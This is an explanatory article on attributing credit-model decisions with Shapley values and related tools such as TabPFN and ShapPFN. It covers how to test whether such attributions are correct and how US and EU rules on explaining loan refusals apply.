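TreeSHAP can't explain an attention network directly, but *TabPFN-3* describes a tool that distils the model into a tree ensemble for a particular table, partly to satisfy regulations that require familiar types of model. A lender could run TreeSHAP on that ensemble. As with the student transformer described earlier, the explanation would apply only if the lender also used the ensemble for its decisions.

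### Compared with whom, and on what scale

The background rows determine whom the applicant is compared with. For a linear model, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the Shapley value under independent filling as

φ_j = β_j (x_j − μ_j)

where β_j is the coefficient and μ_j the background average. Suppose that each missed payment adds 0.45 to the log-odds. If the average applicant has missed 0.5 payments, the example applicant's two contribute 0.45 × 1.5, or about +0.68. If the analyst uses refused applicants as the background, and they have missed 2.4 on average, the contribution becomes −0.18, and two missed payments appear to count in the applicant's favor. Approved applicants are usually a more sensible background for explaining a refusal.

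The output scale also affects the attributions. In the two-feature example, the debt ratio receives 37.5% of the total when we measure risk in percentage points and about 35% when we use log-odds. With several background rows, even the ranking can change. Suppose there are two background applicants. With only the debt ratio known, the model gives 56% for both fill-ins. With only missed payments known, it gives 10% for one and 99.9% for the other. The average probabilities are 56% and about 55%, so the debt ratio ranks first. The average log-odds are 0.24 and 2.35, so missed payments rank first, because log-odds stretch the distance between 99% and 99.9%.

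### Filling in absent features

The choice with the largest consequences is how to fill in absent features. Marginal filling, also called interventional, draws their values from the background rows without regard to the applicant's other features:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional filling, also called observational, uses only values that are plausible given what the lender knows about this applicant:

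v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose that a model outputs 4 if debt is high and 0 otherwise, and ignores missed payments completely. Half of all applicants have high debt, but 90% of those with missed payments do. For an applicant with both, the values of v are:

| Known features | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| High debt | 4 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 3.6 |
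| Both | 4 | 4 |

Only the third row differs. Under marginal filling, learning about the missed payments leaves the chance of high debt at 50%, so the expected output stays at 2. Under conditional filling, the chance rises to 90%, and the expected output to 3.6. Averaging over the two orders gives:

| | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½(2 + 2) = 2 | ½(0 + 0) = 0 |
| Conditional | ½(2 + 0.4) = 1.2 | ½(1.6 + 0) = 0.8 |

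Each row adds up to 2, the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. The marginal values show which inputs the model used to produce this output, while the conditional values show how much we learn about the output from knowing each fact about the applicant.

An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the marginal (interventional) values, because repairing their payment record would leave the output at 4 even though its conditional value is 0.8. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also recommends interventional values for a loan applicant.

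Chen and colleagues tested this on data from LendingClub, a site for loans between individuals. They fitted a logistic regression, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in each order. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. But the test favors that ranking, because for a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. Real applicants also can't set their age to the average or change one feature without affecting others.

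Conditional values are more useful to a validator who suspects that the model is using a proxy. If we replace "missed payments" in the example with race, the 0.8 shows that the score tracks race even though the model never uses it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this effect by training a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but when they added it to the features to explain, it received credit under conditional filling and the importance of the other features fell. The values therefore depend on which columns the analyst lists, including columns the model does not use. Chen and colleagues note that a validator could also find proxies with an ordinary correlation analysis.

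Conditional values also suit researchers who want to learn about the world more than about the model. In another test, Chen and colleagues used gene data from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a LASSO, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because the dropped genes received part of the attribution for the correlated genes that were kept. A model with a different penalty provided some of this benefit without a change in explanation method, because it spread its coefficients over correlated genes.

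*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that marginal filling is the right way to drop a feature. SHAP was originally justified in terms of conditional filling, but its software used marginal filling as an approximation. The paper argues that the original theory was wrong, so attempts to "improve" SHAP by making it more conditional were a mistake.

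The main objection to marginal filling is that it creates rows describing people who could hardly exist, such as someone with no missed payments and five accounts in arrears. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that, with correlated features, some of the filled-in rows fall where the model had little or no training data. A linear model extrapolates linearly there, but a large network could output almost anything, and those outputs would be included in the average. Conditional filling avoids this problem, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that it requires the analyst to model how the features relate to one another, and errors in that model become errors in the explanation.

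Marginal filling is still the better default for explaining a refusal, because assigning a contribution to a column the model ignores misdescribes the model. The lender can reduce the extrapolation by removing near-duplicate columns before training. If the features are independent, the two methods give the same attributions.

### Do additive explanations fit a transformer?

LIME and SHAP both describe a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. This works well for an additive model. For an EBM without pair terms, marginal Shapley values return each curve's contribution relative to the background average. If the EBM has a pair term, they divide it between the two features. In the earlier EBM example, about half of the 0.3 would go to the debt ratio and half to missed payments, raising their contributions to roughly 0.75 and 1.05.

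Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that transformers don't fit this form when the input is a sequence of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. An additive model of text gives each token a weight and adds the weights up:

F = b + Σ w(t_i)

If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 in an additive formula, a review consisting of that word three times should score 3 points more than a review consisting of it once. In a transformer, attention weights sum to 1, so each of k copies of the same token gets a weight of 1/k, and the average of their k identical value vectors is the same vector. The output is therefore identical for one copy and for ten, which contradicts the additive formula unless the weight is zero. The same argument applies at every layer and for any number of attention heads.

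The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in a real transformer and so could in principle reveal the text's length. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of practical size couldn't use this information to undo the averaging. To support this, they trained standard versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on short generated texts whose log-odds were a sum of word weights. These models' scores stayed nearly constant however many times "perfect" was repeated, while simple fully connected networks learned the sum reasonably well. For BERT and GPT-2, KernelSHAP's attributions to each "perfect" were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

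Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s:

F = Σ α_i v(t_i), where α_i = exp(s(t_i))/Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

A token's value is the score it would produce alone, and its importance determines its weight in the average when other tokens are present. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

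To compare the methods, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's. With 5,000 samples, its fast version took about 2 seconds per text, compared with nearly 12 for KernelSHAP. SLALOM was only about as good as SHAP on a conventional test that depends solely on how a method ranks the tokens, so its advantage is in predicting how much the output will change.

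### Tables with a fixed set of columns

All of those experiments used text, and the proof only partly applies to tables. The proof depends on comparing inputs of different lengths, but FT-Transformer receives one token per column for every applicant. Each column also has its own embedding, so no input contains the same token twice.

With a fixed set of columns, a simple transformer can represent an additive model. If it gives all four features the same importance, every weight is ¼, and SLALOM's formula becomes

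F = ¼v(x₁) + ¼v(x₂) + ¼v(x₃) + ¼v(x₄)

which is a sum of one-feature functions, like an EBM without pairs. A trained FT-Transformer will rarely be this simple, because its attention scores usually depend on the applicant's values. How far it departs from a sum is then a question about the particular model, which the lender can check. According to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, the residuals that remain after fitting marginal Shapley values capture the interactions in the model. If they are small, little is lost by giving the applicant one number per feature.

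The proof does matter if the software handles an absent feature by deleting its token. Suppose that four features have equal importance and values of 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 1. Deleting a feature with a value of 0 leaves three tokens and raises the score to 4/3. The deleted feature appears to have lowered the score by 1/3, but the score rose only because the other features' weights grew. If the software instead replaces the feature's value with one that has the same importance and a v of 0, the score stays at 1. A lender using FT-Transformer should therefore fill in absent features instead of deleting their tokens.

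Attributions to past applicants have the same problem, because a model with row attention can take any number of rows. In the earlier KernelICL example, deleting borrower A lowered the prediction by less than A's contribution.

### Removing columns from the context

Tabular foundation models can handle absent features in a way that other models can't. To find out what TabPFN would predict without missed payments, the lender can delete that column from the past applicants' records and the new applicant's row, then run the model again. Rundel and colleagues built a version of KernelSHAP on this idea. Their version runs the model once for each subset of features, so it usually takes less computation than filling in the missing features from two or more background rows.

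They tested it with the first version of TabPFN on three datasets with six features each. For the same computing budget, deleting columns almost always came closer to the exact Shapley values than marginal filling did. But they defined the exact values by rerunning the model on each subset of columns, and treated marginal filling as an approximation to this. The comparison therefore penalizes marginal filling for estimating a different quantity.

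In the debt example, a TabPFN given only the missed-payments column would learn from past records that people who miss payments usually have high debt, and would predict about 3.6. Missed payments would get an attribution of 0.8, as under conditional filling, even if the full model ignored them. Deleting columns shows what information the table contains about the outcome. An applicant who wants to know why the full model refused them still needs marginal filling.

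Rundel and colleagues also applied the Shapley formula to past records, measuring how much each contributes to overall accuracy. They used the results to choose 512 of 3,072 records as TabPFN's context, and on three datasets this gave a higher average AUROC than choosing records at random. Computing the values took nearly 10,000 model runs per dataset, and they can't explain any one applicant's score.

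### Conditional values for any model

Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN to compute conditional Shapley values for other models, including EBMs and boosted trees. Their method works because v(S) is a conditional expectation, which a regression trained on squared error estimates. The lender scores its past applicants with the model it wants to explain. Then, for each subset S of columns, it gives TabPFN only those columns, with the model's scores as labels, and uses TabPFN's prediction for the new applicant as the estimate of v(S). Previously, the analyst had to train a separate regression model for every subset.

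On a dataset of abalone measurements with eight features, TabPFN had an error 3.3% lower than the best earlier method. The error is the squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimated v(S), averaged over subsets and test rows. TabPFN took about 4 minutes on a GPU, while the earlier method took nearly 12 hours on a CPU. Marginal filling had about eight times TabPFN's error because it ignores the strong correlations between the abalone measurements.

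TabPFN did less well when the model to be explained had sudden jumps. On Olsen and Christensen's wine dataset, where that model was a random forest, the best version of TabPFN had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forest regressions. That gap is too large to fit their description of TabPFN as only marginally worse than the alternatives in such cases. A lender with boosted trees should probably use trees for the regressions too.

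A shortcut that leaves the context alone and marks the absent features as missing in the new applicant's row raised the error on the abalone data from 1.142 to 5.802 for the same version of TabPFN. Olsen and Christensen suspect that TabPFN's pretraining tables contained too few cases with whole columns missing. The full method becomes slow as columns are added. The census dataset's 14 features form 16,384 subsets, and explaining the predictions for 162 people took between about 11 hours and three days.

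### Faster explanations

The *TabPFN-3* software connects to shapiq, a library that estimates both Shapley values and interactions among features. It could therefore report the 9-point interaction in the loan example separately instead of splitting it among the features. *TabPFN-3* reports that storing intermediate results for past applicants makes computing explanations more than 120 times faster on large tables. With 200,000 past rows and 500 features, an explanation takes 1.08 seconds per applicant.

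The speed-up depends on keeping the context fixed. Deleting a column changes the vectors of all the past applicants, so the software would have to rebuild the stored results for every subset of features. A lender that wants the full speed-up has to fill in absent features instead of deleting their columns. Filling them in is also the better choice for explaining refusals.

ShapPFN computes its attributions as part of the prediction. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built it by modifying a small version of TabPFN to output a baseline and one contribution per feature, which sum to the prediction. During pretraining, they also chose random subsets of features, filled in the rest from random rows (marginal filling) and averaged the resulting predictions. They penalised the model if the baseline plus the contributions of the chosen features differed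 from that average, which makes KernelSHAP's regression part of the training objective.

On 14 datasets with few features, ShapPFN took an average of 0.06 seconds to explain 50 rows, while KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. KernelSHAP's times ranged from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour, so a few slow datasets account for most of its average. The two sets of attributions agreed closely, with an R² of 0.963. Over a larger group of datasets, ShapPFN's average AUROC was 0.848, the same as for a similar model without the Shapley objective but 0.024 below TabPFN v2's 0.872. That gap is larger than the 0.02 margin the lender set earlier.

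Sena and Azevedo also trained a version of ShapPFN without the Shapley penalty. Its contributions still added up exactly to the prediction, but their R² against KernelSHAP was only 0.179. Contributions can therefore sum to the right total and still match the Shapley values poorly. ShapPFN is also not transparent, because it computes each contribution after its attention layers have mixed all the features.

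ShapPFN closely reproduces KernelSHAP's values, with an R² of 0.963, using a fraction of the computation. This agreement doesn't show that either method describes how the model reached its prediction. KernelSHAP's values are averages that depend on the background rows and on marginal filling. The two loan models described earlier have identical Shapley values for the applicant, so comparing those values would give an R² of 1, but only one of the models would approve the applicant after a cut in debt.

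Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) designed *ExplainerPFN* to estimate attributions without running the model, for outsiders such as an auditor who has a bank's inputs and predictions but no access to its model. They generated synthetic tables, trained a small network on each, computed the network's Shapley values, and trained a version of TabPFN to predict those values from the inputs and outputs alone. ExplainerPFN did about as well as methods that receive between two and ten correct explanations as examples.

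Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that the model's own values can't be recovered this way, and aim for attributions that are true to the data. Suppose that everyone in the auditor's file with high debt has also missed payments, and nobody else has. A model that uses only debt and a model that uses only missed payments would then produce the same file, so ExplainerPFN would have to give the same attributions for both. The bank could find out which feature its model uses by scoring one made-up applicant with high debt and no missed payments.

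## Testing whether an attribution is correct

A lender that tells an applicant "your missed payments counted most" can be wrong in three ways. The software that computes the attributions, called the explainer, may have estimated them badly. The attributions may be accurate answers to a different question from the applicant's. Or they may describe this model correctly, although an equally accurate model trained from another random seed would have refused the applicant for other reasons. More computing time helps only with bad estimates, so a validator needs tests that tell these errors apart. The first tests are the least demanding and need only the model and the explainer. Later ones compare the explainer's output with a known answer.

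### Running the explainer again

The validator first explains the same prediction several times, changing only the random seed and the sample of background rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, did this for German Credit, a standard dataset of about 1,000 loan applicants. An FT-Transformer gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Five runs of KernelSHAP, each with 100 background rows, explained that prediction as follows:

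| Feature | Range of attributions | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

Two of the runs shared no top-three features, so a bank could have sent this person two letters with entirely different reasons. This case is extreme; for the median applicant in the dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

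The five runs disagreed about the most important feature for 68% of the 9,000 test applicants in Give Me Some Credit, a larger dataset, compared with 8% in German Credit. The attribution values changed very little between runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many of them were close in size, so small errors were enough to change their order. High confidence in the prediction didn't guarantee a stable explanation. A validator who measures only the numerical distance between runs would miss these changes in order, which matter to a lender that reports its top few reasons.

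Failing this test means the estimate is too noisy, which more computation can usually fix. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background rows, but in only 19% with 1,600. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, the differences almost disappeared once the explainer used all 313 training rows and all 256 subsets of features. German Credit has 16 features, so KernelSHAP still had to sample subsets, and about 9–13% of pairs differed even with every training row in the background. Explaining the 9,000 applicants with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one GPU, or about ten seconds each. A bank that explains only its refusals could probably use 1,600 rows.

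An attribution can be nearly the same on every run and still be wrong. A popular shortcut makes runs nearly identical by replacing the background rows, which each prediction is compared against, with a few cluster centers. But the centers were a poor substitute for the full background when explaining a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit. The top three features differed from those found with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the background was a random sample of rows.

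### Retraining the model

The validator can then hold the explainer's settings fixed and retrain the model with new seeds. On German Credit and the diabetes data, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. On the two larger datasets, rerunning the explainer changed them more.

If the reasons change after retraining, both explanations may still be correct, each for its own model, and using more background rows won't remove the difference. A lender that retrains every quarter could refuse the same applicant twice for different reasons, so it should find out how often this happens before promising anyone that fixing a particular feature will lead to approval. It could also deploy the average of several models and explain that average, which should vary less. Even if the reasons stay the same, the explainer could be making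 the same systematic error on every model.

### Comparing methods

Many practitioners check one explainer against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

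Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these habits. Feature agreement is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. If SHAP lists missed payments, debt ratio and income, and LIME lists missed payments, income and account age, their feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, so it is 1/3 here.

The researchers then compared six methods on German Credit and on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features, and was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

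Sampling noise probably doesn't explain much of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the results settled or with far more samples than usual. The results for gradient methods suggest that methods disagree because they measure different things. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the row, and integrated gradients agreed with Input×Gradient, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A gradient measures how fast the score would change if the debt ratio moved slightly, whereas integrated gradients compares the applicant with a reference. If the applicant's debt ratio equals the reference value, the gradient can be large while integrated gradients gives the debt ratio a contribution of zero, and both numbers are correct.

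Disagreement is therefore a reason to find out what each method measures, not evidence that a particular one has failed. People seldom do this. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they didn't know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

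Agreement between two attribution methods is weak evidence that either is correct, since both can have the same fault. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to a network's training objective. This could be useful if it leads to a simpler model, but the agreement then can't serve as an independent check on the methods.

### Changing the top features

A more direct test is to change the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. In the original loan example, removing the missed payments lowers the predicted risk more than cutting the debt ratio does. SHAP ranked missed payments first, so its explanation passes. However, the test checks only the ranking, because neither drop equals the feature's Shapley value.

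If changing the top-ranked feature barely changes the score, the ranking may be wrong, or another feature may be keeping the score where it is. For example, a model that rejects anyone with either high debt or missed payments will still reject an applicant who has both if only one is corrected. The validator should therefore also change features in pairs before concluding that the explainer is wrong.

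The main weakness of this test is that, like marginal filling, it can create unrealistic rows. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a table where column x₃ is always the product of x₁ and x₂, so changing x₁ alone breaks the rule. The same paper describes how Slack and others exploited such rows by building models that discriminate on real rows but not on the artificial rows KernelSHAP creates, so KernelSHAP's explanations make the models look fair. A removal test that uses the same artificial rows could confirm the false explanation.

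Retraining the model without the top features avoids unrealistic rows. Krishna and colleagues describe this test, called Remove and Retrain. Like LOCO, it examines a different model from the one in use, and the retrained model may switch to a near-duplicate column. To test the attribution for a single refusal, it is usually better to keep the original model and make only realistic changes to the inputs, such as recalculating the debt ratio whenever income changes.

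### Synthetic data with a known rule

The validator can also create a table in which only certain columns determine the label, train the model on it, and check whether the explainer finds those columns. In *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024) did this to evaluate sTabNet, a sparse network with an attention weight for each feature. They made the classes progressively harder to separate. In the hardest setting, the boosted-tree model XGBoost performed little better than chance, and its SHAP values barely distinguished informative columns from noise. sTabNet's attention weights distinguished them better.

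Raieli and colleagues conclude that attention measures importance better than SHAP, but they computed SHAP for XGBoost and attention for sTabNet, which predicted better on the hard tasks. SHAP may have correctly attributed XGBoost's predictions to noise. As with the learned edges of feature graphs, a mismatch between an explanation and the data doesn't show whether the explanation misdescribes the model.

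A failed synthetic test can mean that the model never learned the rule that generated the data. To rule this out, the validator can skip training and use the rule itself as the model, so that any remaining error comes from the explainer or from what it is designed to measure. Even a perfect result applies only to tables like the synthetic one, because ten independent columns are much easier to explain than 200 correlated ones.

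### A transparent model as the answer key

Fitting an EBM without pair terms to the lender's applicant data gives a test model with realistic inputs and known contributions. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP with marginal filling is perfectly faithful to such a model, however dependent the features are.

Suppose the curves average zero over the background and give the example applicant +0.9 for missed payments. If KernelSHAP returns +0.4 instead, the validator should look for too few samples, the wrong background, or an explainer applied to probabilities instead of log-odds. Researchers ran this kind of check on SHAP and LIME in a 2026 cardiovascular study.

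*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) compared the attributions from several explainers with known contributions. SHAP came closest in both size and direction, while LIME did poorly. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features and with the number and order of the interactions. All of them also did worse on additive models than on the neural networks in the study. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns exact Shapley values, whereas software produces estimates.

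Each curve in an EBM depends on a single column, so impossible combinations of columns don't harm the explanation. A transformer may react erratically to those combinations, so the explainer can pass this test and still fail on the lender's real model. It may also need more samples when there are many interactions. The validator can make the test harder by adding pair terms to the EBM and using n-Shapley values, an extension from the 2022 paper that reports interactions among up to n features.

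### Accurate numbers that don't answer the question

An explainer can pass every test against exact Shapley values and still mislead an applicant about what to do. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* shows this with a single feature x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the model

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. A score of 2 is the maximum, and changing x in either direction lowers it, but this person might conclude from the Shapley value that raising x further would raise the score.

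*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version that covers every complete and linear method. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

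Suppose that a validator wants to use the debt ratio's attribution to decide whether the risk rises or falls as the ratio moves around 45%. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognizing a rising model and specificity the chance of recognizing a falling one, each for the least favorable model of its type. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 1. The proof uses a model that depends only on the debt ratio and holds its predictions near 45% fixed. By completeness, the attribution equals the prediction minus the average prediction, which also depends on background applicants with other debt ratios. Changing the model's predictions at those other ratios can give the attribution any value without affecting those near 45%. A model whose predictions rise with the debt ratio near 45% can therefore have the same attribution as one whose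 predictions fall there.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten small networks on each, chose 20 test rows, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output and at finding the features the output was most sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on these datasets, but not reliably.

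These tasks favor methods that look only at the model's behavior near the applicant's row. SHAP compares the applicant with the whole background, so its values may still explain well why this score differs from the average. But the experiment shows that lenders shouldn't use them to advise applicants on small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a distance δ of its current value, the validator scores n random values in that range. If a real effect reaches at least ε somewhere, and the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting it is at least

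1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five scores give a 92% chance of detection with no false alarms. Checking combinations of features takes far more evaluations, which Bilodeau and colleagues estimate at about 20,000 for ten features at once. A lender seldom knows L for a transformer, but it can score the applicant at every debt ratio from 20% to 45% and see where the decision changes.

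### When a decisive feature scores zero

Another line of criticism concerns exact Shapley values that seem to contradict the model's logic. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a small regression tree with two yes-or-no features, here called A and B:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row to explain has A = 1 and B = 1, so the output is 1. With all four combinations equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Revealing A first raises the expected output by 0.25. Revealing B first raises it to 1.25, and revealing A then lowers it by 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, A's Shapley value is 0 and B's is 0.25. Yet A = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so changing B alone has no effect.

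In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define this kind of importance formally. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They prove that for any number of features above two or three, some yes-or-no functions give misleading Shapley values, for example by ranking an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The proof doesn't show how often trained credit models resemble these functions. It also assumes that all combinations of feature values are equally likely, which isn't true of real applicants' data.

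Defenders reply that Shapley values and relevance are different measures. In the example, zero is the correct average of +0.25 and −0.25. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a zero for an extremely important feature would mislead people however it is interpreted. The calculation is right, but a validator who sees a zero beside "race" will naturally take it to mean that the model ignored race for this applicant. Supporting that conclusion requires changing the applicant's recorded race and rescoring, ideally with several combinations of the other features.

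Some critics would keep Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to v, the function that gives the value of each set of features, and Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing it with one based on sufficiency. If v were 1 for a sufficient set and 0 otherwise, A would get 1 and B would get 0. However, sufficiency must hold for every possible input, including people who could not exist, and proving it is much harder for a transformer than for a small tree.

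Stating the baseline and fixing the list of columns removes some of the other failures. Suppose conditional filling gives the same values as in the earlier loan example. There, the debt ratio adds 3 points if we reveal it before the missed payments and 12 if we reveal it after them, and it ranks second. If the lender adds an exact copy of the missed-payments column, the debt ratio gets ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 12 = 9 points and each copy gets 5.5. The debt ratio becomes the leading reason, although no prediction has changed. Treating the copies as one feature restores the original attributions.

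Naming the comparison group also makes an attribution easier to check. Another analyst can reproduce the claim "Compared with the average approved applicant, your missed payments added the most to your score." The claim is narrower than most applicants would like, because it doesn't show whether they would have qualified without the missed payments. The lender can find that out by scoring the application again without them.

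## Explaining a credit decision

A lender that refuses a loan usually has to tell the applicant why, but the required explanation depends on where the applicant lives. American rules call for a short list of the factors that counted most against the applicant, which is roughly what an attribution method produces. European rules entitle the applicant to an explanation of how the lender used their data, which may have to include how different data would have changed the outcome. Both sets of rules apply even when the model is hard to explain.

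### Adverse action in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and "your score was too low" isn't specific enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender must give every principal reason, and each must describe a factor the lender actually scored. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders call these short statements reason codes.

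The reason a lender gives must be specific. In an example quoted by the law firm Venable (2023), a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". CDIA, a trade body for credit data companies, quotes the rule that a lender must disclose a factor even if its link to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "debt ratio" could be enough.

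The American rules therefore require little detail, but that detail has to be correct. If a lender relies on an attribution method that ranks the wrong feature first, its letter gives a false reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even if a complex algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. It added in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders can't tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it doesn't accurately describe what happened. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that even lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance.

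The withdrawn circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. But a lender that claims its network is too complex to explain no longer faces a published statement from the bureau rejecting that excuse.

### Model risk guidance

Bank supervisors treat a model's opacity as a risk to the bank. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity. Under the guidance, validators should assess whether a model is conceptually sound. When examining the theory behind it isn't practical, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank could follow both suggestions by testing the model's attributions and keeping an EBM as a benchmark.

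The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, also rescinds 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announces a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI.

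The agencies' new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, probably including a tabular foundation model that only returns a probability of default. Banks that buy such a model face a further difficulty, because the guidance recommends understanding the model's design and development data even when the vendor keeps its code and methods private. For TabPFN-3, the development data would include the synthetic tables from pretraining as well as the bank's own records.

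### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the GDPR permits such a decision, for example because it is necessary for a contract, the applicant can usually ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

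Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice extended these rights. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023) concerned a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when a loan officer makes the final decision but almost always follows the score.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile operator turned down a customer for a contract worth ten euros a month. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how the customer asked the agency behind the credit assessment to explain it. On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how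 far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough.

That suggestion describes a counterfactual, which Shapley values don't supply. The two earlier loan models have identical Shapley values, but only one would approve the applicant if they reduced their debt. An American lender could give the same reasons in its letter for either model, while a European lender following the Court's suggestion would have to distinguish them.

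A newer rule, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit, covers more ordinary cases. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, so it also covers loans on which a person makes the final decision. The consumer can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and ask the lender to review the decision. Lenders must also tell refused applicants about the automated processing and how to contest the result. National versions of the rules still varied two days after the deadline, according to Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU*.

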